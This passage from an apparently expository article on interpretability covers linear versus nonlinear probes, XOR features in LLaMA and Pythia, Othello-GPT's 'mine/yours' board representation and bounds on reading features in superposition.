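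Lee and Kondor then studied subject-verb agreement in English. "The dog runs" is correct because both words are singular, and "the dogs run" is correct because both are plural, so agreement is true when two yes/no features match. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models. At the subject and at the verb, 30 linear probes each scored a grammatical property such as number or tense. A second readout predicted agreement from these 60 scores. The second readout's AUROC was as follows.

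| Model | Linear readout | All squares and products | One product | Gain of one product over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The readout with all 1,830 squares and products overfitted its 4,000 training pairs, scoring at least 0.995 on them, so it did worse than the readout with a single product. The linear readout scored above the 0.5 expected for an XOR, probably because the four combinations were not equally common. If most agreeing pairs are singular, a rule that checks for any plural word catches many of the mismatches.

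These gains show that grammatical number can be read from Pythia at each word, and that a readout then needs a product to compare the two words. They don't establish that Pythia stores agreement nonlinearly. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence to keep the readout from recognizing sentences, so the model never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed.

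In practice, a safety monitor may need to flag a chatbot that answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is the XOR of "the request is risky" and "the reply is a refusal". Lee and Kondor tested readouts that received one score for each of these features. A readout with a single product reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear readout.

### XORs that a linear probe can read

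Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features may also linearly represent their XOR, even without an obvious use for it. Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it. He took about 3,000 statements like "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. He ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, recorded the activation vector at the final period in layer 14, and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements.

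On the remaining statements, a linear probe could detect with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was true. Marks then subtracted the negated statements' average activation from the activation of each negated statement, and the other statements' average from each of the others. This prevents a linear probe from detecting "contains not", but a probe could still detect the XOR. In another version, each input was a passage of random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". A linear probe could also detect the XOR of those two choices, and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

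The four-point proof still stands, because it concerns a probe that receives only a and b. If a third coordinate holds the XOR, the points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). These are four corners of a cube, no two of which share an edge, and a plane can separate any subset of them from the rest. Every yes/no function of a and b is then linearly accessible. For example, "both are true" equals (a + b − (a XOR b))/2. Shah offered this as a reason why the extra direction might be useful to a network. But no weighted sum of a and b can produce the XOR, so LLaMA's earlier layers must have applied a nonlinear operation.

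Another of Lee and Kondor's experiments seems to contradict Marks. They gave two Pythia models sentences of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained a linear probe for each of the three truth values at the last token. They then looked for the lowest degree at which a readout could compute various combinations of the three values with an AUROC of at least 0.99. At all six layers tested in each model, "A and B", "A, B and C" and "most of the three" required degree 1, XOR required degree 2, and three-way parity required degree 3. For three-way parity, linear readouts had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.48, quadratic readouts at most 0.68, and cubic readouts at least 0.999. Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the task, not on the depth of the layer.

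The readouts in this experiment, however, received only the three probe scores. If Pythia had already computed the XOR of A and B and stored it along a fourth direction, reducing the activation vector to three scores would discard most of that direction, and the readout would have to compute the XOR again. Each probe separated true from false perfectly, so the readouts received something close to three clean yes/no values, and the XOR of two such values has degree 2 whatever the network does. The 64-dimensional test has the same property, since the outputs of an affine map of two numbers all lie in a plane. Marks's probes received the whole activation vector. A fair comparison would train a linear probe for the XOR on all of Pythia's activations at the same layers.

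A feature's degree depends on what the readout receives as input. XOR has degree 2 as a function of its two features but can have degree 1 as a function of an activation vector. The degree can also change from layer to layer. In the puzzle network, country went from linearly accessible to linearly inaccessible and back within three layers.

### A by-product or a useful computation

If LLaMA gives each XOR a direction as prominent as those of the features themselves, linear probes should generalize badly. If a probe for a were trained only on examples where b is false, a and a XOR b would be identical, and the probe would learn an equal mixture of their directions. Where b is true, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions would cancel and accuracy would drop to 50%. This doesn't usually happen. Marks's own probe for whether a statement is true transferred well from the "Alice"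 statements to the "Bob" ones, although less well from plain statements to negated ones. Another problem is that N features would produce about 2^N if the model also computed XORs of XORs.

Shah replied that the features themselves are probably more prominent than their XORs, and that a modest difference is enough for a probe to generalize. Suppose feature a moves the activation by ±r along one direction, and its XOR with b moves it by ±1 along another. A probe trained where b is false weights the two directions in the ratio r to 1, so its score is ±(r² + 1) in training and ±(r² − 1) where b is true. If r = 1, the score where b is true is zero, as Marks argued. If r = 2, the score falls only from 5 to 3 in magnitude, and every example is still classified correctly. Marks's data are consistent with Shah's reply: "contains not" and "starts with Alice" lined up with the first and third principal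 components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A feature that does not vary in the training data can therefore change a probe's direction without making the probe fail when that feature varies.

The XOR direction may exist by accident, because the layer is wide. A wide layer with random weights mixes its inputs nonlinearly in so many ways that some weighted sum of the results may happen to match the XOR. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives this some theoretical support. It proves that if only a few input features are true at a time, one sufficiently wide layer of random ReLU units makes "both are true" linearly readable for every pair. The readout adds the outputs of units whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of units whose weights have opposite signs. If a and b are linearly readable too, so is their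 XOR, because it equals a + b − 2ab.

Marks tested the accident hypothesis by shuffling the weights within each of LLaMA's parameter arrays, which preserves their overall statistics but destroys what the model has learned. "Starts with Alice" and "contains not" were still readable, since a given word produces the same input vector each time, but a probe for their XOR failed to beat the 75% accuracy of answering yes whenever at least one feature is true. This is good evidence against pure accident, though not conclusive, because a linear probe with 5,120 inputs and about 2,400 training examples could miss a weak signal. Another researcher replied with a simulation of ten random ReLU layers, in which XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Real transformers do tend to hold features redundantly.

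Marks gave most weight to an explanation in which XORs are by-products of learned computation. A model may have a good reason to detect certain combinations, such as "first name Michael and last name Jordan". If many of these useful combinations correlate slightly with "Alice and not", a probe can add them up. The result with shuffled weights can't rule this out, because shuffling also destroys the useful combinations. Marks still found it odd that by-products would allow near-perfect accuracy. Another commenter proposed interference instead. If some attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, handle both features, the model will represent feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. A probe can recover the XOR from this difference, even if it is small, as long as it is systematic.

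Or the model may compute some XORs because it uses them. Shah pointed out that "not" is a natural candidate. Whether a statement is true depends on the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether it would be true without it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests that the later model Llama-3.1-8B needs more than addition to understand negation, even though its activation for "not Y" looks roughly like the sum of one vector for "not" and one for Y. Similarly, whether a piece in the board game Othello belongs to the player about to move is the XOR of its color and whose turn it is. But neither example explains the XOR of "true" and "banana", as Marks emphasized.

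One possible explanation is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because later layers might need any of them. Shah expected XORs to arise partly because they are useful and partly by chance. He argued that combinations of three or more features should be rarer, because they are less useful and less likely to arise by chance. For N features, the number of XORs would then be closer to N² than to 2^N.

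Later work that takes up Marks's claim directly is scarce. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, does so in a toy model. A single layer of 1,000 ReLU units received 100 yes/no inputs, of which three were true at a time. The network had to output "both are true" for every pair of inputs through a linear readout. Training settled on a simple pattern in which each unit gives each input one of two weights, roughly +0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs a and b, the units therefore fall into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 inside each unit, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, their outputs are:

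| a | b | Both weights positive (P) | Only a's weight positive (Q) | Only b's weight positive (R) | Both weights negative (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so every yes/no function of a and b is a weighted sum of them. The function the network was trained to compute is 4(P − Q − R + S), which follows the same sign rule as the proof for random layers. The XOR, which the network was not trained to compute, is (20/3)(Q + R − 2S).

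The table also shows why an ordinary probe may generalize anyway. Reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3, while reading feature a takes weights of at most 4, so a training method that penalizes large weights will tend to produce a probe for a. For example, suppose a probe with no added constant is trained only on the two rows where b is 0. The smallest weights that fit those rows are (10/3)(P + Q − R − S). In the rows where b is 1, this probe gives 0 when a is false and 0.83 when a is true, so a threshold of one half still classifies both correctly. Newgas cautions that this tendency can reverse for some settings if the penalty falls on the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

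Newgas found a similar pattern in a larger network after fixing the first layer at random values and training only the readout, which again suggests that the XOR arises by accident. The error grows quickly as a function involves more inputs, in line with Shah's expectation about three-way XORs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were true at once, training began to produce cruder solutions, some of which just added the two inputs. The toy network, with its clean, sparse inputs, is very different from LLaMA, where the XOR disappeared once the weights were random. If sparsity explains the difference, XORs of rare features should survive shuffling better than XORs of features that are true in half of all inputs, as both of Marks's were.

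## A model of Othello, and other tests of linear against nonlinear probes

One of the best-known gaps between linear and nonlinear probes comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on games of Othello. In 2022, researchers could read the board from its activations with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones. A year later, other researchers changed the labels from each disc's color to whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes read the board from the same network almost perfectly. The network had stored this second label, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of color and turn, rather than color itself.

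### Black, white or empty

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. A disc's color therefore depends on both who placed it and the moves that followed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512 activations per token on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token names the square of one move, and the network learns to predict the next move. It never receives the board, the colors or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy had an error rate of 0.02% even though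 its training data excluded every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to tell from the activation vector whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probe computes one weighted sum for each of the three answers and picks the largest. The MLP probe first passes the vector through a layer of ReLU units. As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

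| After layer | Linear probe, random network | Linear probe, trained network | MLP probe, random network | MLP probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

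The MLP probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on the random network, so it was not computing the board by itself from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network's representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, they adjusted the activation vector at the latest move by gradient descent until the MLP probe predicted a different state for one chosen square. They repeated this edit at five successive layers, because later layers also use activations that the first edit did not reach. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The edits reduced the average count from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions. The count also fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 boards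 that no legal game can produce, so the network clearly uses the information that the MLP probe decodes.

### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labeled discs by owner instead of by color: "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. In the same comparison, a linear probe for color reached at most 75.0%, and a nonlinear one at most 98.7%.

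A little algebra explains all three numbers. Let c be +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Finally, let m be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Then m = pc, and because p² = 1,

c = pm.

Suppose the network stores m along one direction. A black disc projects to +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, and a white disc does the reverse. Over a whole game, the two colors have about the same average projection, so a linear probe can't use this direction to tell them apart. Giving the probe p as well doesn't help, because color is the XOR of p and m, which a linear probe can't compute. An MLP probe can compute it as the product pm with two ReLU units, because pm = |p + m| − 1 when p and m are ±1.

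For this to work, p must also be readable from the activations, and it almost certainly is, because the turn alternates with the position in the sequence. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

The failed linear probes had learned little more than which squares were empty. In the data of Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the rest at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. The linear probe on the random network was wrong 26.7% of the time after the first layer, and the one on the trained network did only a few percentage points better.

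*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supports this reading with a baseline that receives only surface information about the moves, including which player placed each disc, and does not compute which discs flip. This baseline predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear color probe on the network's activations. For the labels "mine" and "yours", a similar baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so that probe must be detecting the effect of the flips.

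Editing the board also became simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation vector at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

A fixed "black" direction could not have worked in this way, because making a disc black means pushing toward "mine" on black's turns and toward "yours" on white's. The gradient edits of 2022 could work on both players' turns because the gradient of pm with respect to m is p, which changes sign with the turn. Their success showed that the network uses the board, but was not evidence that it stores the board nonlinearly.

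*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move refer only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. A network that stores ownership can therefore use one rule for both players, whereas a network that stored colors would have to account for whose turn it is every time it applied the rule. Every disc's ownership label changes after each move, but this adds little work for a transformer, because it computes a new activation vector for each move anyway.

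"Empty" has a direction of its own. A three-way linear probe could read "empty" without such a direction if it were the midpoint between "mine" and "yours", by giving it a constant score that wins when the other two scores are low. But Nanda and colleagues traced the direction to the first layer, where attention heads copy the list of squares already played. For each square, they compared the vector a head writes for "played" with the probe's "empty" direction. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so the two point in nearly opposite directions. After this first attention step, a probe could separate empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy.

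Tracing a readout to its source in this way requires the readout to be linear. A transformer's activation vector is the sum of its components' outputs, so a linear readout splits into one contribution from each component. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses the linear board probes to check its account of what individual neurons detect. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from a shortcoming of these probes, which is that they treat each combination of square and state as separate although squares and states are distinct concepts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the result isn't limited to one network.

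The board does not account for all of Othello-GPT's predictions. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, more often toward the end. Editing the board in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably combines the board with simpler rules that work when few squares are empty.

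### Comparisons with little or no gap

Many features in large language models seemed to need no relabeling. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2, and that nonlinear probes did hardly better. A year earlier, Sam Marks and Tegmark had reported that linear probes separate true statements from false ones, including statements about which of two numbers is larger.

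Garg later measured how well the input text alone predicts location in these studies. Counts of short letter sequences in place names explained 61% of the variance in coordinates worldwide and 46% within the United States. The published probes recovered 63 to 77% of the remaining variance, so the models do seem to encode where places are. Within New York City, however, the names alone explained 33%, while the probes explained 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Garg attributes this to borough names and numbers in the text.

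For the statements about numbers, the wording alone predicted whether they were true with 97 to 99% accuracy. A text classifier trained on those statements scored only 49% on statements about Spanish translations, where the published probes reached 97%. When the wording alone predicts the answer, a linear and a nonlinear probe can score equally well without revealing anything about how the network encodes the feature.

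In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on a harder target, the misconception behind a student's wrong answer. For example, a student who answers "2 ≤ n" to "Solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7" has probably repeated an operation where the inverse was needed. They ran 565 wrong answers, each labeled with one of 23 misconceptions, through six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and tested the probes on mathematical topics absent from training. The linear probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and the MLP probe had 128 ReLU units. They scored both by macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections for each misconception and averages over all 23, so rare misconceptions count as much as common ones.

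The linear probe scored between 0.330 and 0.389 when the prompt included the wrong answer, and slightly lower when the prompt contained only the question. Chance was 0.043. The MLP probe did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons (six models under two conditions), with differences ranging from −0.024 to +0.012. Scores for the same probe varied by up to 0.09 between subsets of the data, so none of these differences means much.

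Kavuri and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is linearly accessible, but the small dataset puts the MLP probe at a disadvantage. For the smallest model, the probe's first layer has about 295,000 weights, trained on only about 450 answers. On a second dataset, with 15,384 answers labeled by the mathematical concept behind the question, the MLP probe scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. The larger dataset may have let it detect a small nonlinear component, but the difference in tasks between the two datasets could also explain the result. Training the probes on a random sample of 450 answers from the larger dataset would separate these explanations. In either case, the linear probe recovered nearly everything that the MLP probe did. Kavuri and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information.

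### A relation that disappears

Two probes can also agree because little information is left to read. For example, CLIP, an image-caption model, loses information about spatial relations from its end-of-text vector. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* measured this loss with 1,491 pairs of captions that differ in one relation, such as "on" and "beneath". The study trained each probe to identify the relation in the original captions and tested whether it identified the new relation in the edited ones. The score is accuracy minus chance, so the maximum for 16 relations is 0.938.

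| What the probe receives | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-text vector, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| End-of-text vector, layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| End-of-text vector, layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| End-of-text vector, layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| End-of-text vector, layer 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts of the caption | 0.359 | 0.218 |

At layer 2, the MLP probe did about as well on the activations as on plain word counts, so it was probably detecting the relation word, mixed in with the rest of the caption. By the last layer, neither probe recovered much information about the relation. The network still encoded the relation there, since a linear probe at the position of the relation word scored 0.933.

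The probes can't rule out that the final end-of-text vector holds the relation in a code too difficult for this MLP to read. Changing a relation moves the vector only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 between the vectors before and after the edit, compared with 0.943 for a change of color. That small movement could still carry information. But CLIP matches a caption to an image by multiplying this vector by a matrix and taking the cosine similarity with the image's vector, so it could make little use of a relation that only a complicated nonlinear readout can recover. After edits to a relation, the image matched the original caption better than the edited one in only 34% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance.

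Much of the loss seems to come from encoding several sentences in one vector. Most captions in the main test had five sentences. When the captions were cut to only the edited sentence, the linear probe's score at the last layer rose from 0.066 to 0.487, while word counts scored 0.938. For changes of color, the linear probe at the last layer did almost as well as word counts even with the full captions.

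### Function vectors and unread answers

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task. Researchers find one for naming capitals by averaging the activation vectors for prompts that include solved examples and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. Adding the difference to the activation vector for a new prompt can make the model name the capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested whether the activations of six models already contained the answers to 12 such tasks without the added vector.

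The study's standard readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to an earlier layer. The logit lens succeeds on a prompt if the first token of the answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the function vector worked but the logit lens found the answer for fewer than 10% of prompts at every layer. The study then trained an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units and a control probe on shuffled answers. In five of the ten cases, the MLP probe recovered the answer, meaning that it succeeded on at least 10% of prompts and beat the control by at least five percentage points.

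| Model | Task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Shuffled control | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | capital of a country | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | yes |
| Llama, base | category of a word | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | yes |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | first letter | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | yes |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | first letter | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | yes |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | capital of a country | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | yes |
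| Llama, base | first letter | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | no |
| Llama, base | color of an object | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | no |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | color of an object | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | no |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | color of an object | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | no |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | synonym | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | no |

The study describes the five recovered answers as nonlinearly encoded, but its evidence does not establish this because it did not compare the MLP with an ordinary linear probe. The logit lens is fixed, and the only trained alternative was a "tuned lens" that rescales and shifts each activation separately. Gemma may well store the first letter of a word linearly, along directions that its output map does not use.

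The five failures are no more conclusive, because in most of them the probe had little chance of succeeding. The data contain only about eight colors and the probe gets ten guesses, so a probe that always lists every color is right whatever the object is. For synonyms, by contrast, the study tested the probe on words it had not seen in training, so it often had to produce an answer that never occurred among its training answers. This is probably also why the MLP probe got 0% on plurals in the base version of Gemma, where the logit lens got 80%. The most informative failure is therefore the one on the first letter in the base version of Llama.

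The scoring also exaggerates the contrast between steering and reading. A function vector for capitals counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the logit lens covers only the first. With its best function vector, the base version of Llama named the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens, applied after the vector was added, found the answer in at most 7.8% of cases at any later layer. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so Llama must usually have produced something else before the capital.

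It's also possible that the activations didn't contain the answer. All the readings in the table come from prompts without examples or an added vector, and on such prompts this model output the right capital only 8% of the time. A function vector can start a computation that would otherwise not have happened. Its success is a reason to look for the answer in the layers after the edit, but it doesn't imply that the unedited activations contain the answer.

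### What a gap depends on

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes in Othello-GPT disappeared when the label was changed, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that this could happen elsewhere. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between them. The unit could be described as representing distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. The second description may be more natural because the law of gravity uses the square, but comparing probes for distance would not reveal that.

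Changing the label does not always close the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In Othello-GPT, the XOR of color and turn gives the label "mine" or "yours", which a linear probe can read. In the four-point picture of BlueDot's puzzle network, the corresponding XOR of food and country puts the positions +2 and −1 on the food axis in one group and +1 and −2 in the other, and no single threshold on that axis separates the groups.

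One could still invent a label that fits, such as "distance from the center", but if a readout's own output counts as the feature, every successful readout is linear. "Mine" and "yours" are more than a convenient relabeling, because the rules of the game depend on them and adding the corresponding direction changes the predicted moves as expected. When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one, it is worth testing whether a linear probe can read combinations of the label with other features before calling the code nonlinear.

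A result also needs checking when the linear and nonlinear probes perform about equally. If both do well, they should also beat a classifier that sees only the input text. If both do badly, they should at least succeed on a similar feature that the layer is known to contain. The MLP probe failed on plurals in Gemma, which were such a feature.

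## More features than dimensions

In the puzzle network, two features shared one direction. Superposition is sharing on a much larger scale, where a layer adds up more feature directions than it has dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d features, some directions must overlap. A readout for one feature then picks up part of the others. This interference does little harm as long as only a few features are active (nonzero) on any one input.

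### Two features on one axis

The smallest example, from Elhage and colleagues, has two features and one dimension. The features have values x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the network stores them with opposite signs, as h = x₁ − x₂. One unit reads the first feature as ReLU(h), and another reads the second as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
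| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readout is exact when at most one feature is active. When both are fully active, they cancel, and the result is the same as when neither is active. In the last row, the stronger feature is read as less than its true value and the weaker one is read as zero.

Suppose the two features are independent yes/no features, each active with probability p. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both are active, which leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or 11% for p = 0.1 and 1% for p = 0.01. The best purely linear estimate of x₁, which is h/2 plus a constant, leaves half the variance unexplained however rare the features are, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this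 pair to show that the number of features a layer can hold depends on which decoders are allowed.

Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them with ReLU units. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, so one active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbor. A small negative constant inside each ReLU unit removes these false readings. But if two features that are not neighbors are both fully active, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. The activation vector is then the same as if only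 that third feature were active, at 0.62, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases from the vector alone.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of toy model with many features. When a layer in this model is wide enough to represent every feature, its loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features and falls in inverse proportion to its width (its number of dimensions). Doubling the number of active features therefore raises the loss about as much as cutting the width to a quarter.

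### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

All these codes are linear representations. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for the features to be linearly accessible as well. They consider m features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active at once. Feature j has a direction W_j, and feature i has a linear probe with weights b_i. The probe's estimate is

b_i·h = x₁(b_i·W₁) + x₂(b_i·W₂) + … + x_m(b_i·W_m).

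The term with b_i·W_i should return the feature's own value, and the other terms are interference. Garg and colleagues require every estimate to be within ε of the true value for every combination of k active features.

The probe can read a feature without pointing along that feature's direction. If W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the two directions overlap, yet the weights (1, −0.75) read the first feature exactly and (0, 1.25) the second. Adding a third feature with W₃ = (0, 1) makes exact readings impossible. Any weights that return 1 for W₁ then return at least 1/3, in absolute value, for W₂ or W₃. The best choice is (1, −1/3), which returns 1/3 for W₂ and −1/3 for W₃.

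In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d. If every overlap is below ε/k, the total error from k active features can't exceed ε. Overlaps that small require d to be about k²/ε², and keeping them small for all pairs of m features multiplies this by a factor of log m. About k² log m dimensions are therefore enough for linear readout. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

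Garg and colleagues also proved that linear readout can't do much better. For a fixed tolerance, any choice of directions and probes needs at least a constant times

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions. It isn't enough to show that crowded directions overlap, because the probes can point elsewhere. In one of their constructions all the features have nearly the same direction, and linear probes still read them.

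The proof instead arranges the products b_i·W_j in an m × m table, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. The vectors have d dimensions, so the table's rank is at most d. A table of low rank can't be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 everywhere else, so if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k. There are then so many such pairs that at least one probe receives this much interference from 2k different features. The interference has the same sign for at least k of them, so an input with only k of these same-sign features active makes the estimate wrong by more than ε.

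Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe barely helps. A function such as the ReLU never reverses the order of two scores, so if the scores separate yes from no after the ReLU, they already did so before it. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for such probes on yes/no features. The ReLU units' success on one axis is compatible with this bound, because their score was an average over inputs where the features rarely coincided, while the bound concerns the worst combination. On that axis, both kinds of readout fail when both features are active. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder, such as an MLP probe, could gain.

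### The sparsest explanation

A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that few features are active. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements, provides one called ℓ₁ minimization. Given the directions and an activation vector h, it considers every set of values that reproduces h exactly,

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_mW_m = h,

and returns the one with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_m|. Minimizing this sum tends to set most values to zero, and efficient algorithms exist for it. Counting the nonzero values directly would be much harder.

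Take the three directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and suppose that only the second feature is active, with value 1. Then h = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting h on the three directions gives 0.6, 1 and 0.8, which looks as though all three features were present. The sets of values that reproduce h are

x₁ = 0.6(1 − t), x₂ = t, x₃ = 0.8(1 − t),

for any number t. Between t = 0 and t = 1 the sum of absolute values is 1.4 − 0.4t, and outside that range it is larger than at the nearer end. The minimum is at t = 1, where x₂ = 1 and the other two values are zero, which is the right answer.

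The decoder fails if the first and third features are both active at 0.5. Then h = (0.5, 0.5), and the true values sum to 1. But x₁ = 0.125 and x₂ = 0.625 also produce h and sum to 0.75, so the decoder returns these wrong values. Both explanations use two features and give the same h, so no decoder could determine from h alone which is correct.

For recovery to work, different sparse combinations must produce clearly different activation vectors. Two combinations of k features differ in at most 2k values, so it is enough for the map from values to activations to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Random directions satisfy it with high probability once d reaches a constant times k log(m/k), and ℓ₁ minimization then recovers every combination of k features exactly. The required width grows roughly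 in proportion to k, whereas the width needed for linear readout grows nearly as fast as k².

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) works this out for a million features (m), 100 of them active (k). Without their constants, the two formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear readout, while a typical language model has 4,096. The comparison is rough. In the paper's simulations, recovery began at about twice the first formula's value, which would be 1,840 dimensions here. The theorem behind the 20,000 figure also only partly supports it. With these values of m and k, the version for numerical features applies only to tolerances above 2.2, which are too large to be useful for values between −1 and 1. The version for yes/no features requires k to be below √m, which the example satisfies.

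### Rare failures and many probes

The worst combination of features may never occur in practice. In a typical combination, the overlaps have different signs and partly cancel, so k overlaps of size 1/√d add up to about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that with random directions and any fixed set of k active features, a constant times k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. This bound grows with k instead of k² because the guarantee allows the readout to fail on a few combinations.

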